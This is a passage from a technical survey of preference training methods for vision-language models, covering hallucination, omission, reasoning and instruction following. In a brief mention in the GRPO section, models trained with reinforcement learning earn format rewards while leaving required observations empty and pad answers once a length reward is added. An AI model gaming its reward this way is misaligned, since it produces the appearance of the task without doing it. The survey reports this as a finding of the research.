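| DAPO | 61.1 | 83.1 | 64.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | 68.3 | 84.1 | 64.5 |

Plain DPO improved descriptions slightly but lowered yes-or-no accuracy by 12 points. mDPO and SymMPO largely avoided this loss, and their caption scores fell by no more than a point. OPA-DPO also kept its yes-or-no accuracy, but its descriptions became much less complete.

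The original model's coverage was 64.0% and its hallucination rate only 4.9%, so changes in coverage could affect the caption score more. Removing every hallucination without naming any more objects would have raised the score only to 78.0. If hallucination did not get worse, OPA-DPO's score of 67.8 implies that coverage fell to between 51% and 53%.

Plain DPO achieved its higher caption score at least partly by making descriptions more complete. Long and colleagues also scored descriptions of photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, against an expanded list of objects, and DPO raised this score from 64.2 to 70.0. Even with no hallucinations, a score of 70.0 requires coverage of at least 53.8%, and the original model's coverage was 50.5%. DPO must therefore have made these descriptions more complete, which it did not do for the LLaVA models that Lee studied.

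### Why one reward for a whole answer encourages omission

The three online methods produced less complete descriptions than plain DPO. In each, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and a program scores each one. Training then makes all the words in an answer more likely or all of them less likely, depending on the answer's score.

Suppose a model writes that a kettle stands on the stove, a pan hangs on the wall and a toaster is on the counter, but there is no toaster. A penalty for the whole answer discourages the correct words "kettle" and "pan" as much as "toaster". The safest way to avoid the penalty is to name only one obvious object, such as the kettle. If each object has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer that names one object is error-free 90% of the time, compared with 73% for three objects and 35% for ten.

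Incomplete labels make the problem worse. If the list of objects in the photograph omits the pan, the model gets no reward for naming it and still risks a penalty for each further object it names.

On a test that divides answers into individual facts, Qwen2.5-VL's detailed descriptions averaged 41.6 facts before training. GRPO reduced this to 31.7 and DAPO to 24.3. Like GRPO and DAPO, DPO treats each answer as a unit, but choosing answers that are detailed as well as accurate can counteract the tendency to include fewer facts. The two online methods, GRPO and DAPO, used different labels from DPO, so the results do not isolate the effect of online training.

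Long and colleagues developed a method called SCAPO that gives each clause its own reward:

- A clause that names any absent object gets −1.
- A clause that correctly names at least one new object, and no absent ones, gets +1.
- A clause that only repeats correct objects gets 0.
- A clause that names no object on the list gets −0.1.

In the kitchen example, the clauses about the kettle and the pan each get +1, and only the clause about the toaster gets −1. The model can therefore learn to leave out the toaster without also leaving out the pan. The small penalty for clauses without objects discourages vague filler.

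This works only if a program can check most of the objects the model names. The researchers therefore used Qwen3.6-27B to mark each of 160 kinds of object as present or absent in 5,000 photographs, and checked samples of the labels by hand. The new labels covered an average of 5.1 objects per answer, compared with 2.7 for COCO's original labels.

SCAPO raised the AMBER caption score to 82.8, almost entirely by increasing coverage from 64.0% to 73.2%. The hallucination rate barely changed, from 4.9% to 4.8%. With COCO's original labels, the same method raised coverage to only 66.1%, so the additional labels were as important as the rewards for individual clauses.

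Changing the reward for the whole answer did not improve both hallucination and coverage. Penalising only hallucination lowered the hallucination rate to 4% on the training measure, but coverage collapsed. Rewarding the caption score of the whole answer instead raised coverage, but it also raised the hallucination rate to 17%.

SCAPO also improved the newer Qwen3-VL, raising its AMBER caption score from 76.0 to 78.8. But SCAPO does not directly reward correct colours, positions or actions, and it ignores objects outside its list of 160.

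### A shift towards no

The online methods made descriptions less complete but hardly changed yes-or-no accuracy on AMBER. Plain DPO lowered that accuracy without making descriptions much less complete, so omission cannot explain the drop.

A model may simply have become more inclined to answer yes, or to answer no. Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, so we can calculate how often a model says yes to present objects and to absent ones from its published accuracy and either the share of yes answers or their precision. The table gives these rates for three early models. Zhao and colleagues, Sun and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used different set-ups, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

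| Training | Yes to present objects, before → after | Yes to absent objects, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO, hardest questions | 90.7% → 87.7% | 31.1% → 24.7% |
| LLaVA-RLHF 7B, all questions | 80.2% → 74.7% | 14.0% → 8.9% |
| OPA-DPO, hardest questions | 79.6% → 68.3% | 9.7% → 3.1% |

All three models answered "no" more often after training, which made them better at rejecting absent objects and worse at confirming present ones. HA-DPO gained overall because its starting model answered "yes" too often. For LLaVA-RLHF the two effects cancelled out, and OPA-DPO lost more than it gained. Almost all of OPA-DPO's shift occurred during supervised fine-tuning, before DPO. After that stage, the model answered "yes" for only 68.4% of present objects and 3.3% of absent ones.

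Wadhawan and colleagues saw a similar shift on NaturalBench, where their models favoured yes before DPO on VaPR and no afterwards, most clearly in LLaVA-1.5-13B. They attribute the shift to better perception and reasoning. This is plausible because the NaturalBench score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B also rose, but a shift from yes to no is not in itself an improvement in perception.

A similar shift could explain much of plain DPO's loss on Qwen2.5-VL. The original model's published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about two-thirds of AMBER's questions have the same correct answer. A model that always gave that answer would score about 66%, only six points below the DPO model. But Long and colleagues do not report how often the DPO model said yes, so it is unclear whether its answers shifted, or in which direction.

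### Format, missing questions and reliance on text

Alternatively, the DPO model may have stopped answering in the required format, as the version of Qwen-VL-Chat trained to prefer GPT-4V's answers apparently did on MME. The PhD results make a general failure of this kind unlikely. After plain DPO, scores fell on three of the four parts, but the score for images that defy common sense rose from 59.5 to 67.9. If the model could no longer give a usable yes or no, that score should have fallen too. Longer prompts could still have caused format errors in the other parts.

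The training pairs may also have contained few yes-or-no questions, but this alone does not explain the loss. Including such questions may help. HA-DPO, which improved on POPE, used about 10,000 pairs in question-and-answer form out of 16,000, and POVID's pairs included questions such as whether a person was standing next to water. But mDPO, SymMPO and OPA-DPO drew on the same model's answers and the same labelling model as plain DPO and had no similar loss. LLaVA-RLHF shifted towards answering no even though its reinforcement learning included 10,000 yes-or-no questions and rewarded correct answers.

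Greater reliance on text is another possible explanation. Plain DPO did worst on the two parts of PhD that add misleading text to the question, where scores fell from 68.2 to 52.9 and from 62.1 to 52.4. mDPO, which trains the model to distinguish between images, improved on both parts, to 70.0 and 66.7. But SymMPO also compares images, and its scores fell to 62.8 and 55.6. Plain DPO's gain on images that defy common sense is also hard to explain if the model simply ignored the images.

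mDPO, SymMPO and OPA-DPO all include an anchor against likelihood displacement, which plain DPO lacks. Displacement could therefore have shifted the plain DPO model's answers to questions outside its training data. Training with DPO and the anchor alone would test this, but the study does not include that combination. It also reports a single result for each method, so a poor choice of settings for plain DPO could be responsible for some of the loss.

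### When a model's description contradicts its answer

A model may answer a yes-or-no question about an object wrongly even when it has recognised the object. Sun and colleagues avoided such questions in MMHal-Bench partly because models' answers sometimes conflicted with their own detailed descriptions.

*Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) examined this problem in eight models, using 670 questions that compare two things in an image. When a model's direct answer was wrong, its own descriptions of the two things usually contained the right answer. Five models consistently leaned towards answering "different" and three towards "same". Giving the models a better view raised average accuracy by only 1.1 points, so poor visibility was not the main cause of the errors. The study does not compare models before and after DPO, but it shows that a model can perceive an image correctly and still answer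 wrongly.

Long and colleagues improved yes-or-no answers by having the model describe the image first, then answer the question using both the image and its description. This raised the original Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on AMBER from 83.9% to 86.9% without any training. The SCAPO model reached 87.4% with the same method, so the description step accounts for most of its 3.5-point advantage over the original model's direct answers. Running the same test on the plain DPO model could help show whether it had stopped recognising objects or only answered questions about them badly.

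## Reasoning, mathematics and knowledge

Many questions about images require calculation, several steps of logic or facts that the image does not show. DPO on general preference data has had small and uneven effects on such questions. Preference pairs built for reasoning have produced much larger gains, especially when researchers combined DPO with other losses.

### General preference data

Li and colleagues found that DPO on VLFeedback raised Qwen-VL-Chat's MME cognition score by 9.5%, with the clearest gains in code and translation. Chance could explain much of this improvement. The resulting model, Silkie, also did better on MathVista and MMMU, which have many more questions. The table compares Silkie with other models that Li and colleagues tested before and after preference training. LLaVA-RLHF was trained with reinforcement learning and the others with DPO.

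| Model after training | MME cognition | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silkie | 362.5 → 397.1 | 40.0 → 42.5 | 35.9 → 37.4 |
| POVID | 316.1 → 334.6 | 26.7 → 26.1 | 35.3 → 34.0 |
| HA-DPO | 316.1 → 313.9 | 26.7 → 26.6 | 35.3 → 34.9 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 260.0 → 273.2 | 25.2 → 25.0 | 33.1 → 30.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | not tested | 35.1 → 36.2 | 37.0 → 36.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | not tested | 31.3 → 32.0 | 34.0 → 33.1 |

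POVID and LLaVA-RLHF improved on MME cognition but not on MathVista or MMMU, so a higher cognition score does not reliably indicate better reasoning. Silkie is the only model in the table that improved on all three tests.

Silkie's gains are still modest. It answered 25 more questions correctly on the 1,000-question version of MathVista that Li and colleagues used. The MMMU scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 900, the size of that test's validation set, so the gain there is 14 questions. A net gain of 14 is statistically significant at the 5% level only if training changed the outcome on no more than about 50 questions, counting both new successes and new failures. For a gain of 25, the limit is about 160, so the MathVista result is more convincing.

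The benefit also depended on using GPT-4V's ratings to select the pairs. When Li and colleagues instead always used GPT-4V's own answer as the preferred response, the MathVista score fell to 37.7 and the MMMU score to 32.8.

VLFeedback also helped two LLaVA-NeXT models, one built on the language model Vicuna and the other on Mistral. Both gained about a point on MathVista. On MM-Vet, the Vicuna version gained 5.9 points and the Mistral version only 0.4.

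### Does MMMU depend on the language model's knowledge?

Li and colleagues attribute the LLaVA-NeXT models' lower MMMU scores to the test's reliance on knowledge stored in the language model, and suggest that differences between language models could be responsible. Reliance on stored knowledge could explain why better use of images does not raise the score, but not why the score would fall, since each model has the same language model before and after DPO. Differences between language models could at most explain why Qwen-VL-Chat gained and the LLaVA-NeXT models did not. Even that is uncertain, because Silkie was trained for three times as many passes at ten times the learning rate.

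Chance is a simpler explanation. The Mistral version's drop amounts to one question and the Vicuna version's to eight.

MMMU scores often fall slightly after preference training. They fell for POVID, HA-DPO and LLaVA-RLHF, and for four of the six models that Wadhawan and colleagues trained on VaPR. These drops are consistent with a slight loss of knowledge, but they could also come from worse reasoning or from changes in how the models answer. A text-only knowledge test before and after training would help separate these causes.

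### Why plain DPO can harm step-by-step solutions

Suppose a model solves a geometry problem in ten steps and makes its only mistake in step eight. The final answer is wrong, so the solution becomes the rejected answer in a preference pair, and DPO trains the model to assign lower probability to all its tokens, including those in the seven correct steps. If the chosen solution began with identical text, the effect on that text would cancel out, but separately sampled solutions usually diverge early, even when their first steps are equivalent.

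The model can also lower the loss without locating the mistake, because small changes in token log-probabilities add up over a long solution. With $\beta$ at 0.1, reducing the log-probability of each token in a 350-token rejected solution by 0.06 lowers the solution's implicit reward by 2.1, which is enough to cut the loss from 0.693 to about 0.12.

Ranking two finished solutions is also easier than writing one. To write a solution, the model must choose a suitable token hundreds of times, each time continuing from its own earlier choices. If training adds a 0.1% risk of going wrong at each token, a 300-token solution will go wrong about 26% of the time, while a one-letter answer will hardly be affected.

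*Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of failure in InternVL2-8B, an earlier InternVL model. After large-scale DPO, 16.4% of its step-by-step answers were gibberish or repetition from which no final answer could be extracted. In one example, the model reached the right answer by comparing a swimmer's times at two competitions, then kept producing empty numbered steps until it hit the length limit.

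The model scored 72.7% with step-by-step answers on M3CoT, a set of multi-step multiple-choice questions about science, mathematics and common sense. If the 16.4% of answers that were unusable came from this test and all counted as wrong, the model got about 87% of the others right. Plain DPO therefore seems to have damaged the model's ability to finish a solution more than its ability to find the right answer, although the unusable answers may have been concentrated on harder questions.

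### Mixed preference optimisation

Wang and colleagues developed mixed preference optimisation (MPO) to correct this. It combines three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$$

The DPO loss teaches the model which of two answers is better. The quality loss judges each answer separately against a moving threshold:

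$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \delta) - \log \sigma(\delta - \hat r_l)$$

The threshold $\delta$ in the quality loss is a running average of earlier implicit rewards. Once the rejected answer's reward is far below $\delta$, lowering it further barely reduces the loss, and the chosen answer's reward must still rise above $\delta$ on its own. Under plain DPO, a very low reward for the rejected answer also removes the pressure to raise the chosen answer's reward. Likelihood displacement can still occur with the quality loss, because if all rewards fall together, the threshold eventually falls too.

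The generation loss is a supervised loss on the chosen answer, averaged over its $|y_w|$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = -\frac{1}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)$$

The generation loss trains the model to produce the chosen answer. At the start of training on a 300-token solution, with $\beta$ at 0.1, it raises the probability of each token only about a twelfth as strongly as the DPO loss does. The DPO loss weakens as the margin between the chosen and rejected answers grows, and the generation loss is the stronger of the two once the margin exceeds about 3. The generation loss therefore matters most after the model can already distinguish the two answers.

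### Pairs from correct and incorrect solutions

MMPR, the training set for MPO, has about 3 million pairs. About 2.5 million come from questions with a known answer, covering science, charts, mathematics and text in images. InternVL2 models wrote up to 32 solutions to each question. Solutions with the correct final answer became chosen answers, and those with a wrong or missing final answer became rejected answers. Each question contributed at most 15 pairs.

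Wang and colleagues left out general questions about photographs here, because a program might reject a correct answer worded differently from the reference. For these and other open-ended questions, they used a second method, which supplied the remaining 750,000 pairs. They cut one of the model's answers in half and had the model finish it without seeing the image. They then labelled the original answer as chosen and the version with the new ending as rejected. The model often had to guess at details in the second half, which made hallucinations more likely. This method used 43% fewer tokens than RLAIF-V's method of checking each claim separately, and it reduced hallucinations about as well.

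Checking only the final answer allows faulty reasoning into the chosen solutions. In one of the paper's examples of successful reasoning after MPO, the model calls $2z - 15$ an angle, then sets it equal to the length of a side, 9. It correctly concludes that $z$ is 12, so the solution would pass the check despite the error.

### How MPO compares with plain DPO

Wang and colleagues first compared the losses by training InternVL2-8B on pairs made from M3CoT's training questions. The table shows the model's accuracy when it answers directly and when it works through the problem first.

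| Training | Direct answers | Step-by-step answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 57.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on chosen solutions | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| DPO | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| Quality loss only | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| DPO and generation loss | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| DPO and quality loss | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| All three (MPO) | 77.7 | 79.1 |

Plain DPO improved both direct and step-by-step answers more than supervised fine-tuning did, but it left direct answers better than step-by-step ones, whereas MPO made step-by-step answers the better of the two. Adding either the quality loss or the generation loss to DPO produced nearly all of MPO's gain on step-by-step answers, and the quality loss alone worked almost as well. The generation loss is therefore not the only effective remedy for DPO's problem with long solutions.

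Another result supports the idea that the model had drifted too far. One variant of DPO updates the reference model every few steps, which lets the trained model keep moving away from its starting point. The model trained this way scored 75.9% with direct answers, about the same as with plain DPO, but only 66.8% with step-by-step answers.

Training on the full MMPR dataset also improved reasoning on tests other than M3CoT. With step-by-step answers, MathVista accuracy rose from 56.8% to 67.0%. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen solutions alone reached 64.2%, so about three-quarters of the gain did not require rejected answers. Rejected answers mattered more on M3CoT, where supervised fine-tuning produced about half of the improvement. The larger InternVL2-76B improved from 23.7% to 30.6% on MathVision, a collection of competition mathematics problems with images.

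MMMU scores rose as well, from 51.2% to 54.0% for the 8B model and from 58.3% to 64.4% for the 76B model. The original 8B model's scores seem to come from direct answers, so some of its gain may come from letting it reason first. Even so, preference training does not have to lower MMMU scores if the preference pairs include solutions to science and mathematics problems.

Text-only tests show a more mixed effect on knowledge. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, the 8B model fell from 73.2% to 71.0%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same solutions caused more than half of this drop. The model improved from 62.0% to 64.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and from 15.6% to 20.8% on TheoremQA, which requires applying scientific theorems. MPO may have weakened some academic knowledge while making the model better at using the knowledge it retained.

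### Weighting descriptions and reasoning separately

MPO still treats each solution as a single unit. *Fine-Grained Preference Optimization Improves Spatial Reasoning in VLMs* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits it into a description of the image and the reasoning that follows. In one example, a model must estimate the height of a kitchen island. The better response mentions the bar stools in its description, then adds a 20 cm gap to their 75 cm height to get 95 cm. The worse response leaves out the stools and halves a height of 90 cm without justification.

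The researchers generated such solutions with a tree search that used several vision-language models. At each step, the models proposed ways to continue, and evaluators used a map of distances in the scene to help score the proposals for visual accuracy, spatial accuracy and logic. The search dropped proposals with negative scores and explored the promising ones further.

Their loss, fDPO, gives each part its own $\beta$:

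$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fDPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta_d F_d + \beta_r F_r\big)$$

$$\beta_r = \beta\,[1 + \alpha(2w - 1)], \qquad \beta_d = \beta\,[1 - \alpha(2w - 1)], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\lambda(\Delta_r - \Delta_d)\big)$$

The subscripts $d$ and $r$ stand for description and reasoning. $F$ is the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected versions of a part, and $\Delta$ is the difference between their quality scores. The part with the larger quality difference gets more weight. The reasoning part usually had the larger difference, and Shen and colleagues also found it harder to improve.

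The table shows accuracy on SpatialRGPT-Bench, which has comparison questions, such as which object is wider, and measurement questions, mostly about distances and sizes.

| Training | 4B, comparisons | 4B, measurements | 8B, comparisons | 8B, measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.4 | 30.7 | 79.7 | 37.1 |
| DPO | 79.2 | 56.6 | 91.4 | 68.2 |
| fDPO | 87.3 | 66.8 | 95.5 | 77.3 |

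Ordinary DPO produced most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning. The further gain from fDPO is surprisingly large for such a small change to the loss. The best results used $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.6$. With these settings, if the quality difference is one point larger for reasoning than for description, $\beta$ rises by only 9% for reasoning and falls by 9% for description.

fDPO is identical to DPO when $\alpha$ is 0. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 changes $\beta$ by at most 10%, yet it raised the 4B model's accuracy on widths from 45.1% to 51.9%. Training may be unusually sensitive to this balance, but the gain could also come from differences between training runs. Repeating both methods with several random seeds would help show which explanation is right.

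The method also leaves part of the original problem unsolved. A single wrong step still lowers the probability of the entire reasoning part, although that step no longer has to affect the description equally.

### Online reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Since 2025, many researchers have trained reasoning with GRPO, which scores groups of the model's own answers and needs no preference pairs. If answer $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, its advantage over the rest of its group is

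$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If 3 of 14 answers are correct and each earns a reward of 1, their advantage is about 1.9, while the 11 wrong answers get about −0.5. Like DPO, GRPO can penalise correct steps in a wrong solution. But it keeps drawing new answers from the current model, so a problem such as endless repetition would lower the reward as soon as it appeared, whereas DPO's fixed pairs would stay the same.

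Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, compared the methods on questions about distances, sizes and directions in videos of rooms. All the methods started from the same Qwen2-VL models.

| Training | Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 32.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.6 | 38.1 |
| DPO | 23.9 | 32.6 |
| GRPO | 35.4 | 40.7 |

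DPO hardly helped, and Liao and colleagues suspect that their preference pairs were the reason. They made each rejected answer by changing the correct answer to a wrong one. If the correct distance is 2 metres and the rejected answer is 5, the model learns to avoid 5 but gets little guidance about 3 or 4. GRPO's reward, by contrast, depended on how far a numerical answer was from the correct one. Shen and colleagues' large gains with DPO on measurement questions also suggest that better pairs could have helped, although they used different models and a different test.

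The best 2B model learned to give a short answer immediately, so the experiment also doesn't show that GRPO taught the models to reason at length. Versions trained to think first or describe the video first scored only 29.6 and 31.2, respectively. Most of the best model's gain came from questions with numerical answers. Its accuracy on counting rose from 21.4 to 53.6, but its accuracy on the order in which objects appeared stayed at 18.9.

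The gap was much smaller in *Structured and Abstractive Reasoning on Multi-modal Relational Knowledge Images* (2025), which tested eight tasks on images of entities and the relations between them. A 7B Qwen model averaged 68.8 with DPO as its second stage of training and 69.9 with GRPO. The entire difference came from one task, on which DPO scored 66.5 and GRPO 75.3. Both averaged about 69.2 on the other seven.

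Shukla and colleagues found that GRPO did substantially better than DPO on two tests of questions about several images, MANTIS and NLVR2, but worse on a third, BLINK. They attribute the uneven results to GRPO's sensitivity to the reward and the training settings. Liao and colleagues also had trouble with rewards, because some answers earned full marks for format even though they left the required observation empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model padded its answers with more empty sections.

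These comparisons favour GRPO overall, especially when a program can measure how close an answer is to the truth. Its advantage varies with the quality of the preference pairs and the design of the reward. GRPO also takes more computation because it has to generate new answers throughout training.

### When DPO is useful as a first stage

GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer receives the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 14 answers has about a 25% chance of containing a correct one. If earlier training raises the success rate to 20%, the chance is 96%. DPO or MPO can provide that earlier training, using correct solutions collected in advance by sampling more answers or by using a stronger model.

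InternVL3.5 uses MPO in this way, followed by GSPO, a variant of GRPO. Wang and colleagues report that the two stages together performed significantly better than either stage alone, at a fraction of the computing time. They also observed that stronger models were more stable during online training. Because the MPO stage uses answers collected beforehand, the model cannot exploit flaws in the reward by producing new kinds of answers.

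The InternVL3.5 team was able to run the online stage without a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Liao and colleagues, who did not run a DPO stage first, found that training easily collapsed without such a penalty, though a very small one prevented this. The difference is consistent with the claim that a preference stage makes online training more stable, but the two teams also used different models, data and algorithms.

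A preliminary DPO stage probably adds less when the model already solves a fair share of the problems and its developers have enough compute to generate many new answers. Qwen3-VL, for example, was trained without one. GRPO loses its main advantage on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as open-ended explanations of an image, and it also needs a model to judge quality.

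## Instruction following, conversation and refusals

Many requests about images have no single correct answer, such as those for an explanation, advice or a caption in a certain style. Training a language model on images can make it worse at such requests, even those without an image. Researchers have used DPO to reverse this decline, to teach models to follow exact instructions and to make them refuse harmful requests.

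### Repairing a weakened language model

Vicuna-13B, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-13B, scored 6.57 on its own on MT-Bench, a text-only test in which GPT-4 rates 160 answers from 1 to 10. After training on images, LLaVA scored 5.99, less than the smaller Vicuna-7B (6.17). Li, Lin and Pei (2024), in *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models*, blame the training data. Most image questions are about what the picture contains, while text data also includes reasoning, writing and programming. LLaVA's developers had mixed 40,000 text-only examples into the data, but this did not prevent the decline.

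To repair it, Li, Lin and Pei collected 5,084 questions about images, half of them about scientific graphs. LLaVA answered each question four times, and Google's Gemini Pro rated the answers on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. The answer with the highest total score became the chosen answer, and one scoring at least two points lower became the rejected answer. The researchers picked Gemini to avoid training on the preferences of GPT-4, which grades several of the tests.

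The study compared DPO with three supervised methods on the same questions. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trained the model on answers written by Gemini. Rejection sampling used the best of LLaVA's four answers to each question. SteerLM put each answer's ratings into the prompt, so the model learned to write answers of a requested quality. The table includes AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's text answers to those of an older OpenAI model, and MMBench, a multiple-choice test of visual knowledge and reasoning.

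| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-1.5-13B) | 5.99 | 79.3 | 36.3 | 73.1 | 67.4 |
| Supervised, Gemini's answers | 5.01 | 50.2 | 36.5 | 63.7 | 65.4 |
| SteerLM | 5.70 | 68.8 | 35.2 | 67.0 | 65.1 |
| Rejection sampling | 6.22 | 74.9 | 38.0 | 70.6 | 67.6 |
| DPO | 6.73 | 86.4 | 41.2 | 79.1 | 66.8 |

DPO improved conversation with and without images, although every training pair contained an image. Rejection sampling used largely the same preferred answers but produced less than a third of DPO's gain on MT-Bench, which suggests that the rejected answers contributed to DPO's gain. But the comparison favours DPO. Li, Lin and Pei tuned DPO's settings on LLaVA-Bench, one of the tests in the table, but kept LLaVA's original settings for the supervised methods, including a learning rate eight times DPO's. That higher rate may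 have caused some of the damage.

DPO leads Vicuna by only 0.16 points on MT-Bench. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5, each model's score has a standard error of 0.2, so the two models may be equally good. The recovery from 5.99 is harder to attribute to chance.

Li, Lin and Pei also tested the labels by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in some pairs. The MT-Bench score dropped to 6.35 with a quarter of the pairs swapped, 6.26 with half and 5.99 with three-quarters. They take this as evidence that Gemini's labels contain a strong signal. But with half the pairs swapped at random, the labels no longer favour better answers on average, and the model still scored 0.27 points higher than before training. Over a third of the gain may therefore have had nothing to do with which answer was better, though a difference of that size could also be due to chance.

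The MMBench score fell by 0.6 points, a drop small enough to be chance. LLaVA-RLHF scored 60.1 on the same test, 7.3 points below LLaVA-1.5. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same pairs also improved it, even though the 13B model had written the answers. Its MT-Bench score rose from 5.87 to 6.23 and its MM-Vet score from 30.5 to 39.8.

Later models lost text ability too. In *OmniAlign-V*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared several vision-language models with language models of the same families. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult text requests, Qwen2-7B scored 32.8 and Qwen2-VL-7B only 6.5. When they trained a LLaVA model with better text-only examples, its win rate against GPT-3.5 on Arena-Hard rose from 21.6% to 55.7%. But its MM-Vet score fell from 41.2 to 38.3, and it did slightly worse on open questions about images. Repairing a model's text ability does not necessarily improve its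 conversations about images. Li, Lin and Pei's pairs may have improved both because they included images.

### Pairs made by dropping constraints

A reader may like an answer that doesn't follow the instruction. For example, if someone asks what the chefs in a photograph are doing, in 20 to 30 words and without mentioning any utensils, a 60-word description fails even if it is well written.

In *MM-IFEngine*, Ding, Wu and colleagues built 23,000 preference pairs to teach this kind of instruction following. GPT-4o proposed a task for each image or adapted an existing question. A language model then added 3 to 12 constraints, drawn from 32 types such as length, format, keywords and tone, and removed any that conflicted. A 78B version of InternVL2.5 wrote the chosen answers. The researchers kept answers that met at least 80% of the constraints, so some chosen answers still break some of them.

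Qwen2-VL-7B generated the rejected answer from the instruction with all its constraints removed. In the chefs example, it might write 60 words and mention a frying pan. DPO then pairs both answers with the full instruction, so the model learns to prefer the one that follows the instruction.

The MM-IFEval benchmark has 300 questions with an average of about five constraints each, and 100 perception questions with known answers, such as which letters remain visible when half of a poster is covered. A program checks constraints such as word limits, and a language model judges the others. To judge tone, the judge compares the answer with one that the tested model wrote without being asked for that tone.

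The table also includes MIA-Bench, an older test of instructions about images, and IFEval, a text-only test of constraints that a program can check.

| Model and training | MM-IFEval, constraints | MM-IFEval, perception | MIA-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.7 | 40.0 | 80.5 | 47.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.0 | 38.0 | 87.7 | 52.6 |
| DPO | 55.2 | 43.0 | 88.1 | 59.7 |
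| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 45.9 | 21.0 | 83.3 | 50.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.3 | 19.0 | 86.5 | 56.3 |
| DPO | 58.7 | 21.0 | 90.0 | 69.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers worked slightly better than DPO on MM-IFEval's constraints. DPO was clearly better on IFEval, where its gain was more than twice that of supervised fine-tuning. Neither method changed perception much, since a three-point change on that part of the test is only three questions.

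DPO also had milder side effects than supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen2-VL, supervised fine-tuning lowered OCRBench from 86.7 to 81.8 and MMStar from 60.8 to 57.1. After DPO, OCRBench was 86.8 and MMStar 58.5, while MM-Vet rose from 63.3 to 66.1. The average over eight standard tests was 72.3 before training, 70.7 after supervised fine-tuning and 72.4 after DPO. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to the KL penalty underlying DPO, but they used a learning rate 20 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for DPO, which could also explain it. LLaVA-NeXT's average rose slightly with both methods.

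The missing constraints seem to explain only part of the gain. In another experiment, Ding and colleagues generated the rejected answers by giving Qwen2-VL-7B the full instruction without the image, so these answers had the same constraints to follow as the chosen ones. DPO on these pairs still produced about two-thirds of the improvement on the three instruction tests. The chosen answers came from a much larger model, which probably followed the constraints better anyway, so almost any weaker answer made a useful contrast.

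### Constraints on newer models and on what to look at

DPO still helps newer models follow constraints. *VCIFBench* (2026) tests how well models follow instructions about videos. After DPO, Qwen3-VL-8B followed 5.9 percentage points more of the 306 main instructions (about 18), and MiniCPM-o-4.5 followed 7.5 points more. The share of individual constraints they met rose by less than four points. Small gains on single constraints add up when an instruction has several. For example, a model that meets each of five constraints 85% of the time, independently, meets all five 44% of the time, while one that meets each 89% of the time meets all five 56% of the time. The improvement on *VCIFBench* carried over only modestly to MM-IFEval.

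Preference training can improve instruction following even when no program checks whether answers meet the constraints. On the text benchmarks of Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on checkable constraints with preference training on a language model's ratings of how well each answer served the request. In the 8B model, preference training matched reinforcement learning on IFEval and came within two points of it on Multi-IF, which tests instructions over several turns. Some of the prompts used in preference training contained constraints, so answers that ignored them were less useful.

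Most of these constraints concern only the wording. A model could write 25 words about chefs without using the photograph and still pass. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (He, Ju and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of earlier tests, including MM-IFEval. Its own constraints depend on the image, such as describing what the pedestrians in a street are doing and ignoring the vehicles. Half of a model's score depends on whether GPT-4o judges that the model met the constraints, and half on whether the model's answer is better than one it wrote without the image.

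The 10,000 preference pairs from He and colleagues follow the same idea. Some rejected answers come from an instruction with constraints removed, and others from an image with the relevant objects masked or edited. Two human annotators checked 200 pairs, and both preferred the chosen answer in 80% of them. The researchers report that training on their data improved instruction following and maintained or improved general visual understanding.

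This approach is still weakened by its use of a language model as the grader, which may misread the image or reward style. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) avoids a grading model by using only constraints that a program can check, but this excludes many of the constraints that matter most for images.

### Checking whether an answer fulfils the request

An answer can also fail to give the person what they asked for without breaking any explicit rule. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs*, built preference pairs around this broader idea of instruction following.

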